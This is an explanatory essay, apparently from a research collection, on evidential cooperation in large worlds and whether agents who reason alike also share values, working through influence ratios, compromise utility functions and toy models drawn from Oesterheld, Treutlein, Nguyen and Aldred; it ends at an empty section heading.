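# Do agents who reason alike share values? An objection to evidential cooperation in large worlds

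## How cooperation through correlated decisions works, and where values enter

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that a person should further the values of distant agents they can never reach, because doing so is evidence that agents who reason the same way are furthering that person's values. Caspar Oesterheld (2017) developed the idea at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), the research group that hosts the paper, now calls it ECL. CLR's *Overview* lists the small literature that followed, though CLR does not currently treat ECL as a research priority.

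ECL is a kind of trade, so it needs partners who want different things. An agent's likely partners are those who reason like her, because her choice is evidence about theirs. One objection is that if agents who reason alike also tend to want the same things, her likely partners have nothing to trade with her.

### The donation game

Oesterheld explains the mechanism with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Hofstadter sends twenty people the same letter, and each must answer C, for cooperate, or D, for defect, without talking to the others. Each C pays every other player $2, and each D pays its sender $5. The players care only about their own bank balances, and they know that Hofstadter picked them because they think alike about strange decision problems.

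Suppose k of the other 19 players cooperate. A cooperator then receives 2k dollars and a defector receives 2k + 5, so defecting pays $5 more whatever k is. If all twenty defect for that reason, each gets $5, whereas if all twenty cooperate, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A lone defector would get the most, $43, and a lone cooperator would get nothing.

Now suppose the other 19 are exact copies of the player, deciding in the same circumstances. If the copies decide deterministically, they all send the same answer, so the only possible payoffs are $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect. Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the idea that similar reasoners should cooperate for this reason. Looser similarity can also be enough. If a player believes that her cooperating raises each other player's probability of cooperating by d, then cooperating brings her an expected 19 × $2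 × d and costs her $5. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff if d exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

Decision theorists disagree about whether she should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by what she should expect on learning that she has done it, including what similar players do. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts only what her act causes. Her answer doesn't affect anyone else's, so she defects, even against exact copies. Functional decision theory, a newer rival of CDT, also leads to cooperation, but through different reasoning. The agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure that her copies also run, and picks the output that is best when all of them produce it.

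Oesterheld's argument works with most non-causal decision theories, but it won't persuade convinced causal decision theorists. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20 per cent took the other. The objection about values matters to people who already accept non-causal reasoning.

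### From one partner to a very large universe

With a single partner, the condition for cooperating is short. Let two agents each choose between keeping a benefit b_own and giving the other a benefit b_other. Write P(C|C) for the probability that the partner cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and P(C|D) for the probability that the partner cooperates given that one defects. Cooperating is then worth P(C|C) × b_other in expectation. Defecting is worth P(C|D) × b_other + b_own, because a defector keeps b_own whatever the partner does. Cooperating comes out ahead when

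b_other > b_own / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

Oesterheld considers a case where each agent is 80 per cent likely to do whatever the other does. The partner's probability of cooperating is then 0.8 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if she defects. She should cooperate only if her partner's cooperation would bring her more than 5/3 of what she gives up, so giving up 3 units requires a benefit of more than 5. With perfect correlation, the benefit only has to exceed what she gives up. If the two probabilities differ by only 2 percentage points, it must be more than 50 times as large. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* applies the same reasoning to two players who can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and who each believe that their own cooperation makes the other's 50 percentage points more likely. Each expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by cooperating.

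Few pairs of people on Earth meet such a condition, because they differ too much and usually know too much about each other. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has learnt to predict the replies to Hofstadter's letters and who tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. If the player trusts the forecast, she learns almost nothing more about the others from her own choice, so she loses her reason to cooperate.

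A very large universe eases both difficulties. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, point out that the region humans can observe is probably a small part of what exists, and that the whole may be infinite. We receive no forecasts from beyond that region, and there may be so many agents there that weak correlations add up. The donation game works the same way on a small scale. Paying $5 to give someone $2 would be a bad bargain even between two perfect copies, and is worthwhile only because each player can receive money from nineteen others. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of all agents make decisions unrelated to one's own. If the rest number a billion, and one's cooperation makes each of them just 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, one should expect ten million more cooperators.

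That sum leaves out what the ten million agents want. If they all share one's values, they cooperate by giving up things one would have wanted them to pursue.

### The compromise utility function

Outside the game, agents don't choose between options labelled C and D, so they need some account of what counts as cooperating. Oesterheld describes someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can gain 1 more unit by her own values, or produce 100 units by the values of distant agents who also care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an art lover faces the reverse choice in a world rich in interesting things but full of neglected suffering. If their decisions correlate, both do better when each takes the opportunity worth 100 to the other. The gains from trade are what every party gains this way, by its own values, compared with a world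 in which each pursues only its own values.

Most cases are less symmetrical. To cover them, Oesterheld proposes that every cooperator maximise, in her own part of the universe, a compromise utility function, which is a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

Here uᵢ measures how good an outcome is by cooperator i's values, and λᵢ is the weight those values receive. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the additive form follows from a mild requirement: if every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high.

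Choosing the weights is harder. An agent who tilts them towards her own values should expect her counterparts to do the same, and then everyone misses chances to help others at little loss to themselves. Oesterheld therefore favours impartial weights, set so that each cooperator expects the same gain. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Both writers warn against just rescaling everyone's utility function to a common range and adding up. A millionaire who gave a beggar's wishes as much weight as her own would spend half her resources on them and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. Treutlein prefers to derive the compromise from bargaining theory.

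Some similar reasoners do not belong in the sum. A partner must care about what happens in the part of the universe where others can help. Oesterheld invents a species, the Namuhs, who think about decision theory even more readily than humans do but care only about other Namuhs, whose bodies could not exist under the physics of our region. Humans can do nothing for them, however closely the two species' reasoning matches. Others must also be able to discover and serve the partners' values, and the trade must produce a gain. A queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples gain nothing by working for each other if each has a hundred tons of steel and they are equally good at making either product.

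Direct repayment is unnecessary, though. Ann may be able to help only Ben, Ben only Carla, and Carla only Ann. If all three reason alike, Ann still has reason to help Ben, because helping him is evidence that Carla will help her. An agent deciding whether to practise ECL therefore has to consider the whole population of agents whose decisions about cooperating correlate with hers, and how values vary within it.

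### Three claims in one objection

The objection that values and ways of deciding go together can mean at least three things about that population. Each would weaken ECL in a different way, and answering one may not answer the others.

The most sweeping version of the objection is that everyone who accepts ECL ends up with the same values. Oesterheld traces it to a form of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts as real as scientific ones. If any rational inquirer would discover those facts, and if being rational includes using the right decision theory, then agents with the right decision theory might all arrive at the right morality. ECL would then be redundant, because each cooperator would serve all the others by pursuing her own aims. Trade is also impossible in Treutlein's model, which sorts agents into types by their values and circumstances, if every agent is certain that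 all the others belong to her own type. Correlated reasoning would still have a small role in helping agents coordinate towards a shared goal, though not in compromising between different goals. For example, agents who all wanted some theorem to have a proof somewhere in the universe, and saw no value in a second proof, would need to avoid all working on it at once. Oesterheld rejects the premise, arguing that a decision theory is about how to reach goals and leaves open which goals to have.

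Full convergence would be false if even two adherents of ECL wanted different things, but that would not show that either one's choice is evidence about the other's. A critic can therefore grant that adherents of ECL hold every sort of value and still claim that each one's choices correlate mainly with those of adherents who share her values. Agents who accept the same decision theory share only part of a decision algorithm, which is the whole procedure by which an agent reaches a choice, including how she forms beliefs. The other parts might be similar only in agents with similar histories and aims. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which such a pattern is plausible.

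This claim threatens the size of the gains. In Treutlein's model, when the number of agents is large, a compromise benefits agents of a given type only if

(share of other types) × (gain from each one's cooperation) ≥ (share of own type) × (loss from each one's cooperation).

The shares are the agent's own beliefs about who the other players are, and Treutlein argues that they can also reflect her doubts about whether those players reason similarly enough. A weakly correlated partner thus counts much like a rare one. Suppose a compromise gains an agent 3 units for each cooperator of the other type and loses her 1 unit for each cooperator of her own. If the two types have equal shares, she compares a gain of 1.5 with a loss of 0.5 and should join. If the other type's share is only a tenth, she compares a gain of 0.3 with a loss of 0.9 and should stay out.

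The parties could then look for a more modest deal. In Treutlein's examples they find one, but it is worth less. Treutlein lets two types divide their resources between their own values and the other's, with diminishing returns to each. If returns grow with the square root of the resources spent, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the belief in the other type, so halving the belief leaves about a quarter of the gains. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains shrink less. How much the claim weakens the case for cooperation therefore depends on the influence ratio, which is one's correlation with an average agent of different values divided by one's correlation with an average agent of the same values.

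On the remaining version, an agent correlates with many others whose values differ from hers, but these others are an unrepresentative sample of the agents who practise ECL. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Jim Buhler points out that Oesterheld tacitly assumes the opposite, that the values of one's correlated agents roughly match those of all superrationalists. Buhler doubts this, and holds that a human's correlated agents either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict.

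Suppose half of all agents who practise ECL care most about happiness and half about knowledge. One human cares about neither, and nine in ten of the agents correlated with her care most about knowledge. This skew doesn't reduce the number of her trading partners, and the gains may be just as large, but it changes the weights in her compromise utility function. If she splits her help evenly between the two values, much of it goes to agents whose behaviour isn't correlated with hers, at the expense of those whose cooperation she is relying on.

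To put ECL into practice, Oesterheld suggests learning about the cooperators' values by studying superrationalists on Earth, then people in general, and then the evolutionary and cultural processes that shape values anywhere. Oesterheld grants that there are few superrationalists on Earth and that accidents of history may have shaped what they want. Better research could in principle correct for that. But even complete data on the values of all superrationalists in the universe would not determine how much weight to give each value, unless the data also showed which superrationalists reason enough like the person assigning the weights.

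## Oesterheld's case that similar reasoners can hold different values

The argument from moral realism to full convergence works only if every rational inquirer finds the moral truth, and Oesterheld notes that only some moral realists expect this. It also depends on the unstated assumption that agents who discover what is right come to want it. A sadist who concluded that cruelty is wrong but still wanted to be cruel would continue to have values of her own to trade.

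### What convergence would do to ECL

Suppose the argument succeeded, and every agent whose decisions correlate with a given person's had the same utility function u. The compromise utility function would then be

u* = λ₁u + λ₂u + … + λₙu = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)u.

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the choices it leads to. Under convergence, someone who maximised u* would therefore do exactly what she would have done if she had never heard of ECL, so ECL would be redundant but not harmful. She could lose by following ECL only if she got the facts wrong, for example by spending resources on values she believes her counterparts hold when none of them do.

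Shared values can still leave agents with a problem of coordination. A total utilitarian, who wants the sum of happiness to be as large as possible, can add to that sum wherever she is without knowing what anyone else is doing. Oesterheld describes such a utility function as one that splits into local terms, one for each agent's actions:

uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = uᵢ,₁(a₁) + uᵢ,₂(a₂) + … + uᵢ,ₙ(aₙ),

where aⱼ is what agent j does. Average utilitarianism doesn't split up this way, and concern for biodiversity may not either, because an extra species adds less variety if others have already preserved it. What one agent should do then depends on what the rest are doing.

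Another puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter shows the difficulty. Twenty people may each send in their name. If exactly five do, those five win a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody wins anything. Imagine that all twenty want only that somebody should get the money. Their values don't conflict at all, yet they fail if everyone replies and they fail if nobody does. If they all have to follow the same rule, the best one is to reply with probability 1/4, and their chance of success is then

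(number of ways to choose 5 people from 20) × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4)¹⁵ ≈ 0.20.

If each letter also carried a different number from 1 to 20, the recipients could guarantee success by all choosing the same rule, such as "only numbers 1 to 5 reply". People who reason alike are more likely to choose the same rule, so correlated reasoning is useful here even when everyone has the same values. This use may be small, because Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about distant worlds have goals that mostly split into local terms.

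### Why a decision theory leaves values open

Oesterheld's first reply to the convergence argument is that agents don't need the correct decision theory to cooperate. EDT supports cooperation, and so do timeless decision theory (a forerunner of functional decision theory) and updateless decision theory, whose followers act as they would have committed to acting before learning how things turned out.

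These theories differ in other cases. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks for $100. On heads, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails. An ordinary follower of EDT who has seen tails keeps her $100. Both would cooperate with sufficiently similar players in the donation game, though at most one of them has the right theory. An argument about what agents with the right decision theory would value therefore doesn't cover everyone who might cooperate. A realist could answer that agents can find the moral truth without a flawless decision theory, in which case the argument may still cover most of them.

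Oesterheld also sees no sign of convergence among actual people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory but have significantly different values. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a short summary of the 2017 paper, reports the same of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Some agree on decision theory but disagree strongly about values, while others share values but disagree about decision theory.

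This evidence is thin because it concerns a few members of one species and one small intellectual movement, none of whom has finished thinking about morality. A realist who expects rational agents to converge eventually can reply that these people simply haven't converged yet. The evidence may still be enough for ECL. If a present-day human's choices are evidence about anyone's, they are presumably evidence about the choices of agents who are also far from the end of moral inquiry.

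The strongest reply is that decision theories, at least as people discuss them today, concern instrumental rationality, which is skill in achieving goals and not in revising them. An agent who follows EDT picks the strategy α that maximizes the expected value of her utility function uᵢ, given that she adopts α. Her utility function is a fixed input to this calculation. The rule stays the same if another agent's utility function replaces hers, and it gives neither agent a reason to change what she wants.

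### The donation game for sadists

Oesterheld illustrates this with a variant of Hofstadter's game. An organiser selects twenty sadists who enjoy only torturing others and who make decisions in similar ways. Instead of dollars, the players win hours with a slave whom they may torture. If the numbers are the same as in the dollar version, they win 760 hours in total when everyone cooperates and 100 when everyone defects.

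Cooperating is instrumentally rational for each sadist, for the same reason as in the game played for money, but defecting is the moral choice because it reduces the total amount of torture. A decision theory that supports cooperation between similar players therefore helps the sadists torture more. Oesterheld grants that most real sadists have other goals too, and that good decision-making might lead some of them to seek professional help. But the example only has to be coherent, because if a pure sadist can follow a decision theory correctly, then doing so doesn't require decent values.

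A realist could object that this idea of a decision theory is too narrow, and that the best decision theory would tell even a sadist to do what is right. Oesterheld allows that someone could construct such a theory by combining the correct decision theory with the correct morality, and that some people might regard the result as objectively correct. But a sadist would have no instrumental reason to adopt it, and an ordinary decision theory would serve her own values better. Whether agents with other values keep using ordinary decision theories matters more for ECL than what the combined theory is called.

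Cooperators also keep the different values that made cooperation worthwhile, even though ECL leads them all to maximise the same compromise utility function. Oesterheld compares them to an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain, where the authorities punish anyone who isn't a good Catholic. She behaves like a sincere believer because doing so serves her own interests. Cooperators likewise adopt the compromise only because it benefits the values they already have.

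Oesterheld therefore concludes that values and the use of non-causal decision theories are orthogonal, meaning that either can vary without the other. The paper compares this claim to the orthogonality thesis, defended by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2014, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's thesis is broader, because intelligence includes both skill at forming true beliefs and skill at pursuing goals. Oesterheld's case needs part of this broader thesis, since a realist may hold that agents converge because good inquirers find moral truths along with other truths. Pointing out that decision theories take goals as given does not answer this objection. The paper refers to the literature on Bostrom's thesis for an answer and adds no separate argument.

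### The worry about near-copies

Even if any values can go with any decision theory, a person's choices might be evidence only about agents almost identical to her. Those agents would probably share most of her utility function, so she would have hardly anyone to compromise with. Oesterheld is sceptical of this worry because a very large set of possible minds could follow the same decision theory. Two followers of EDT, for example, can differ widely in their values and in how they assign conditional probabilities. Oesterheld offers this argument tentatively, since there is no agreed formal account of decision-making, or of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that includes her.

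On this reply, agents can hold different values, which makes trade possible, but they can also assign different probabilities, which could destroy the correlation that trade depends on. A full answer to the worry therefore requires some reason to think that values in particular can vary without disturbing the correlation.

Oesterheld's general discussion of similarity gives a reason to think that similar reasoners can hold different values. In the donation game, one near-copy may have forgotten a childhood memory, another may be better at basketball, and a third may have received the letter in a different typeface. Their decisions remain strongly correlated as long as these differences don't affect how any of them reasons. CLR treats the content of an agent's values as another difference that doesn't affect reasoning. An apple lover who can get apples by pressing a button faces the same decision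 as a money lover who can get money that way, provided they want their rewards equally strongly. CLR adds that the size of the reward may matter, because an agent with an enormous amount at stake has more reason to avoid a mistake than one with little to win.

Whether values are harmless in this way depends on why the agents cooperate. Oesterheld points out that someone who acts only for some reason X learns nothing from her act about agents who don't care about X. Suppose a person devoted to reducing suffering cooperates because helping other values is evidence that others will help hers. An art lover can cooperate for the same reason, even though her values are different, so the choice of one is evidence about the other. But if the person devoted to reducing suffering cooperates only because compassion inclines her to be generous to strangers, her choice is little evidence of what an art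 lover without compassion will do, even if both accept EDT.

### Independent in principle, correlated in practice

The 2017 paper claims that values and decision theories are independent in principle, so that no combination of them is ruled out. Readers commonly take it to assume that the two don't correlate at all, which Oesterheld expressly denies. Oesterheld expects that they could well correlate in practice across the universe, and mentions several ways this might happen when surveying what superrationalists value, but considers it "very unlikely" that the correlation is strong enough to make ECL much less relevant. The paper leaves open whether decisions correlate especially strongly among agents with the same values, and how far cooperators would then form clusters.

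The misreading may come partly from CLR's summary, which assumes that decision algorithms and values are "distributed orthogonally", so that nobody could infer an agent's values from how she reasons. This assumption is about how common each combination of algorithm and values is, and it is much stronger than the claim that every combination is possible.

A made-up example shows the difference between the two claims. Suppose that half of all agents want to reduce suffering and half want to promote art, and that 3 per cent of the suffering reducers but only 1 per cent of the art lovers accept ECL. Any combination of values and theory is possible here, yet three quarters of those who accept ECL are suffering reducers. Suppose again that a compromise gains an agent 3 units for each cooperator of the other type and loses her 1 unit for each cooperator of her own type. By the condition in Treutlein's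 model, a suffering reducer's gain is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and her loss is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so she only breaks even. If the acceptance rates were 2 per cent and 1 per cent, her gain would be 1 and her loss about 0.67, so she should join. A fairly modest correlation can thus cancel the benefit of a fairly good compromise, although she might still find better terms.

Oesterheld's judgement that the actual correlation is weak enough therefore matters a great deal, but the paper gives no estimate of its strength. The arguments about sadists and possible minds can't supply one, because they show only that agents with other values could reason as we do. Some such agents probably exist in a sufficiently large universe, but we don't know what proportion of the agents correlated with us they make up, and a larger universe would also contain more agents who share our values.

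Oesterheld also moves quickly from the claim that agents with a variety of values will adopt decision theories like ours to the conclusion that their decisions will correlate with ours. Jim Buhler objects to this step in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, arguing that for their decisions to correlate, two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of turning evidence into beliefs, and compatible evidence. CLR likewise warns that sympathy for superrationality is a small part of how a person reasons, and that pairs of people similar enough to cooperate on this basis may be extremely rare.

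Oesterheld acknowledges that the general principles of correlation are hard to pin down, and usually refers to similar decision algorithms, not just shared theories. But the paper's argument for a variety of values is about decision theories, and two agents who share a decision theory can easily choose differently because other parts of their algorithms differ. Two followers of EDT might interpret the same cosmological evidence differently, so that only one believes the universe is large. They could then make opposite choices about ECL while agreeing on every question of decision theory.

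## Whether our choices correlate mainly with agents who share our values

Differences like these weaken the correlation between most pairs of agents, but a large universe can contain enough agents to make up for this. In Oesterheld's example, one person's cooperation could therefore be evidence of ten million more cooperators.

A large universe doesn't help in this way when the correlations are uneven. Suppose that eight million of the ten million extra cooperators share her values. They would otherwise have worked for those values full time, so she loses 1 unit for each one who helps others instead. The other two million have different values, and she gains 3 units from each. She loses 8 million units and gains 6 million, for a net loss of 2 million. In a universe ten times as large, her net loss would be 20 million.

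There is some reason to expect our choices to correlate more with those of agents who share our values. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred imagine a person facing a series of partners who resemble her less and less. The series runs from a copy who differs only in the colour of her shoes, through a copy who has lived elsewhere for a year, an identical twin and a random human, to a random intelligent being. Along the series, the partners' decisions presumably correlate less with hers, and their values probably overlap less with hers too.

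### A million agents

Nguyen and Aldred use a toy model to work out how uneven these correlations can be before cooperation stops being worthwhile. The model contains 1,000,000 agents, of whom 10,000, including the person deciding, have exactly the same values. The other 990,000 want things she considers neutral, such as paperclips. Each agent can defect by producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate by producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over what all the agents value. The person's choice raises the probability that any other given agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if that agent shares her values and by 0.001 if it doesn't, so the influence ratio is 0.5.

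If she defects, her values receive her own $1 and about $20 from others who share them:

$1 + 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 ≈ $21.

If she cooperates, one per cent of her $3 goes to her own values, which is $0.03. Every other cooperator also contributes $0.03 to them. Her choice is evidence of about 20 more cooperators who share her values and 990 who don't, so her values receive

$0.03 + (20 × $0.03) + (990 × $0.03) ≈ $30.

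She should therefore cooperate. Almost all of the $30 comes from agents with other values, while almost all of the $21 comes from agents who share hers.

In the model, the weakness of the correlations also matters less when the population is larger. If both correlations were a hundred times weaker, defecting would bring about $1.20 and cooperating about $0.33, because the dollar she can take for certain would outweigh everything else. But if the population were also a hundred times larger, the totals would return to $21 and $30.

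Changing only her correlation with agents of other values has a very different effect:

| Correlation with agents of other values | Influence ratio | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1 | $60 | $21 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | $30 | $21 |
| 0.0005 | 0.25 | $15 | $21 |
| 0.0002 | 0.1 | $7 | $21 |

In the last two rows she should defect, and a larger population would only widen the gap.

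### The threshold

Nguyen and Aldred refer to a critical ratio below which ECL isn't worthwhile. The following derivation isn't theirs, but it uses their setup. Let N be the number of agents, f the fraction who share the person's values, and g the factor by which cooperating multiplies what an agent produces. Let a be her correlation with agents who share her values and b her correlation with the rest. In a large population her own contribution is negligible, so the two choices are worth approximately

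defecting: a × fN

cooperating: gf × [a × fN + b × (1 − f)N].

The factor gf appears because each cooperator produces g and a fraction f of that serves her values. As long as gf is less than 1, cooperating is better when

a/b < g(1 − f) / (1 − gf).

With g = 3 and f = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2.97/0.97, or about 3.06. Her correlation with agents who share her values can thus be up to about three times as strong as her correlation with the others. Put the other way round, the influence ratio b/a has to exceed about 0.33. (With only a million agents, the dollar she can take for certain raises this to about 0.34.)

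When few agents share her values, the required influence ratio is close to 1/g, so larger gains from trade let her tolerate more unevenness. If cooperation multiplied resources by 10, a ratio of about 0.09 would be enough, but if it multiplied them by only 1.5, she would need about 0.66.

Nguyen and Aldred give several reasons why the gains might be high. Returns may diminish within the region one agent can affect, so the first resources anyone there devotes to a neglected value achieve a great deal. Some agents are also better placed than others to serve particular values, and some values combine easily. In an example Nguyen and Aldred quote from the researcher Richard Ngo, one society cares most about happiness and another about meaningful relationships. Each could do a lot for the other's value with little loss to its own.

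If cooperators misjudge what others want and waste half of what they produce, a gain factor of 3 falls to 1.5 and the required influence ratio doubles. Nguyen and Aldred expect agents to be fairly competent at helping one another, partly because future agents will know more. They also warn against cooperating only with agents who know how to help us but whom we are bad at helping. Similar agents would probably adopt the same policy, and those we can't help would have no reason to join.

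### What the model leaves out

The setup becomes less realistic as more agents share the person's values. If everyone shared them, all $3 from her cooperation would serve those values, so cooperating would beat defecting even if she ignored correlations. With g = 3, this is true whenever more than a third of agents share her values. Some real situations may be like this, but in others an agent gains nothing by passing resources to those who share its values. In Treutlein's condition for joining a compromise, by contrast, a larger share of agents with one's own values always counts against joining.

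The gains from cooperation probably also grow with the variety of values, because an agent who can choose among many value systems is more likely to find one that she can easily help. The toy model leaves this out by fixing the product of cooperation at $3. Suppose instead that the product falls steadily from $3 when hardly anyone shares the person's values to $1 when everyone does. With an influence ratio of 0.5, the advantage of cooperating then grows as the share of agents with her values rises to a quarter, and shrinks after that. Nguyen and Aldred report that in some models the effect of diversity is strong enough to change whether a larger share of like-minded agents favours cooperation or counts against it.

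Another limit, which bears directly on the objection about values, is that the model treats the correlations as given, although two agents' decisions correlate only if their situations are similar enough. Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil note in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, an earlier draft of the explainer, that everyone faces the same choice if all value systems are equally common and neutral towards one another. In the toy model, that would mean a hundred value systems with 10,000 adherents each.

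Now suppose that some value systems are much rarer. Cooperators benefit each value system in proportion to its number of adherents, so an agent with a very rare value gets little from them and does better by taking her certain $1. With the model's other figures unchanged, an agent whose value has fewer than about 1,000 adherents should defect, even if she reasons exactly like someone whose value has 10,000.

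Values can thus affect decisions about cooperating without affecting how anyone reasons, because they affect what each agent stands to gain. Agents who share a value face the same calculation, but it may differ for agents with other values, which would weaken the correlation between the two groups' decisions. How much this matters depends on how unequal value systems are in size and bargaining position, and on whether agents know enough about these inequalities to act on them. If nobody knows whether her own value is common or rare, everyone may still face roughly the same calculation.

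### How near-copies affect the average

The influence ratio compares averages. The agents who share a person's values include her near-copies, but may also include a great many strangers who came to the same values independently. Her choices might correlate no more with these strangers' choices than with those of agents who have different values. Near-copies could therefore be too rare to affect the ratio much.

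But they don't have to be common. Suppose her correlation with every stranger in the toy model is 0.001, whatever the stranger's values, and ten of the 10,000 agents who share her values are near-copies with a correlation of 0.9. The near-copies contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9 to the sum of her correlations with like-minded agents, and the other 9,990 contribute about 10. Her average correlation with like-minded agents is then about 0.0019, which is nearly the figure Nguyen and Aldred assume. With thirty near-copies, the average would be about 0.0037 and the influence ratio 0.27. Defecting would then bring about $38 against $31 for cooperating, so thirty agents in a million would be enough to reverse the answer.

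Near-copies may be plentiful. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into parallel branches, some of which closely resemble our own. Nguyen and Aldred count such branches as one reason to expect many agents whose decisions correlate with ours, but concede that these agents might largely share our values, "making cooperation less useful". The total number of correlated agents is therefore a poor guide to the number of useful partners.

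### Arguments about the actual ratio

DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably can't guide advanced superintelligences either. On the essay's model of decision-making, agents are plausibly "much more correlated" with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the toy model, defecting would be better than cooperating if the correlation were more than about three times as strong. At ten times, cooperating would bring $7 and defecting $21. But if cooperation multiplied resources by much more than 3, cooperating could still be better even with a large imbalance in correlations.

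*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives a related reason to expect an imbalance: agents' decisions probably correlate because the agents share a common origin, which would also have shaped their values.

Nguyen and Aldred argue that effective reasoning converges. If one way of reasoning is objectively rational, agents who reason well should approach it. If none is, successful agents should still come to reason alike, because some ways of reasoning work better than others. Some agents will then conclude that they should cooperate with their copies, apply the idea more widely, and arrive at something like ECL. Nguyen and Aldred infer that our decisions about ECL are evidence about those agents' decisions, but acknowledge that this reasoning is contested.

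The convergence argument makes it plausible that our choices correlate at least somewhat with those of some agents who have different values. In a very large universe, that may give us many correlated partners, but it doesn't establish a favourable ratio of these partners to correlated agents who share our values. Agents who share our values are under the same pressure to reason well, and they may resemble us in other ways too. Anyone using the argument to support ECL has to show that those other similarities make little difference to the decision.

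A more promising reply is that the decision to cooperate is abstract enough for them not to matter. Nguyen and Aldred treat correlation as a property of particular decisions, not of agents. They illustrate this with three agents who reason very similarly:

- A can keep $1, or give B $4 by clapping her hands.
- B can keep $1, or give C $5 by whirring her antenna.
- C can keep $2, or give A $7 by stamping her wheel.

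As with Ann, Ben and Carla, none of these agents can repay the one who helps her, and here their options also differ. But each can see her choice as keeping money or giving it. If A gives, she can then expect C to give too, and $7 is better than $1. Humans and distant agents might likewise face the same general question of whether to commit to helping others who practise ECL, even though they would carry out the commitment in different ways.

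Finnveden makes a similar argument about following a general procedure for cooperating. Agents who followed it would share the gains fairly, and would depart from their own aims only when they could expect to benefit by their own values. Since the case for adopting the procedure doesn't depend on anyone's particular situation, one agent's decision to adopt it is plausibly quite analogous to another's. If so, an agent's values would make little difference to the correlation, and the influence ratio could be close to 1.

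Unequal stakes can still break the symmetry between A, B and C, even if their choices are described in the same words. Suppose their choices correlate only partly, so that each one's giving raises the others' probability of giving by d. A risks $1 for a chance of $7, so she needs d to exceed 1/7. B risks $1 for a chance of $4 and needs more than 1/4. C risks $2 for a chance of $5 and needs more than 2/5. If d were 0.3, A and B would each have reason to give on these figures alone, but C would not. Once A works this out, she has no reason to give, because only C can help her. B then loses her reason too, because only A can help her.

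The reply also requires that agents can commit themselves. A person may sincerely resolve to serve many values and yet have to decide again when doing so requires a sacrifice. Her later decision may be evidence mainly about agents facing a similar concrete choice, not about everyone who once considered the general question. She could try to bind her later self, for instance by spending time among people with different values, but choosing such a specific plan is also less like what distant agents are deciding. The more a person's cooperation depends on such details, the more her history and values can affect the correlation.

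Nguyen believes the ratio is above the critical level, but Nguyen and Aldred take no joint position on which ratios are plausible. They call the ratio's size "highly contested" and a large source of uncertainty about whether ECL should change what anyone does. The argument from abstraction somewhat supports Nguyen's view, but we can't use it to determine whether the ratio is 0.5 or 0.1 without knowing how strongly stakes and personal history affect such decisions.

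### Powerful partners and similar partners

A well-measured ratio could still be misleading if it counted all agents equally, because some can help much more than others. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that misaligned superintelligences, meaning extremely capable AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend, may have the most power to benefit us, but that our decisions may hardly correlate with theirs. Our close copies in other branches of the universe correlate strongly with us, but they have less power, and what they would do anyway is already quite good by our values.

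The expected benefit from a partner depends on how strongly our choices correlate with hers, multiplied by how much she can do for our values. If a superintelligence could do a thousand times as much for our values as an ordinary cooperator, but our correlation with it were a thousandth as strong, the expected benefit from each would be the same. A low average correlation with agents who have other values is therefore less of a problem for cooperation if the most powerful of them correlate with us more than the rest do, and more of a problem if they correlate with us less.

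An average can also conceal groups of good partners. Take the last row of the table, where the influence ratio is 0.1 and cooperating with everyone brings only $7. The average correlation of 0.0002 with agents of other values could arise because 90,000 of them, belonging to nine value systems, have a correlation of 0.002 with the person deciding, while the remaining 900,000 have a correlation of only 0.00002. She could then propose to herself a smaller compromise that covers only her own value system and those nine. If these agents' decisions about the smaller compromise correlate just as strongly, and each cooperator spreads her $3 over its 100,000 members, a tenth of every contribution goes to the person's values. Cooperating is then worth

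$0.30 + (20 × $0.30) + (180 × $0.30) ≈ $60,

compared with $21 for defecting. An unfavourable average thus doesn't rule out trade with a cluster of agents who have other values but decide as she does. To benefit from such a cluster, however, she has to know which nine value systems its members hold.

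## Whose values count if the cooperators are an unrepresentative sample

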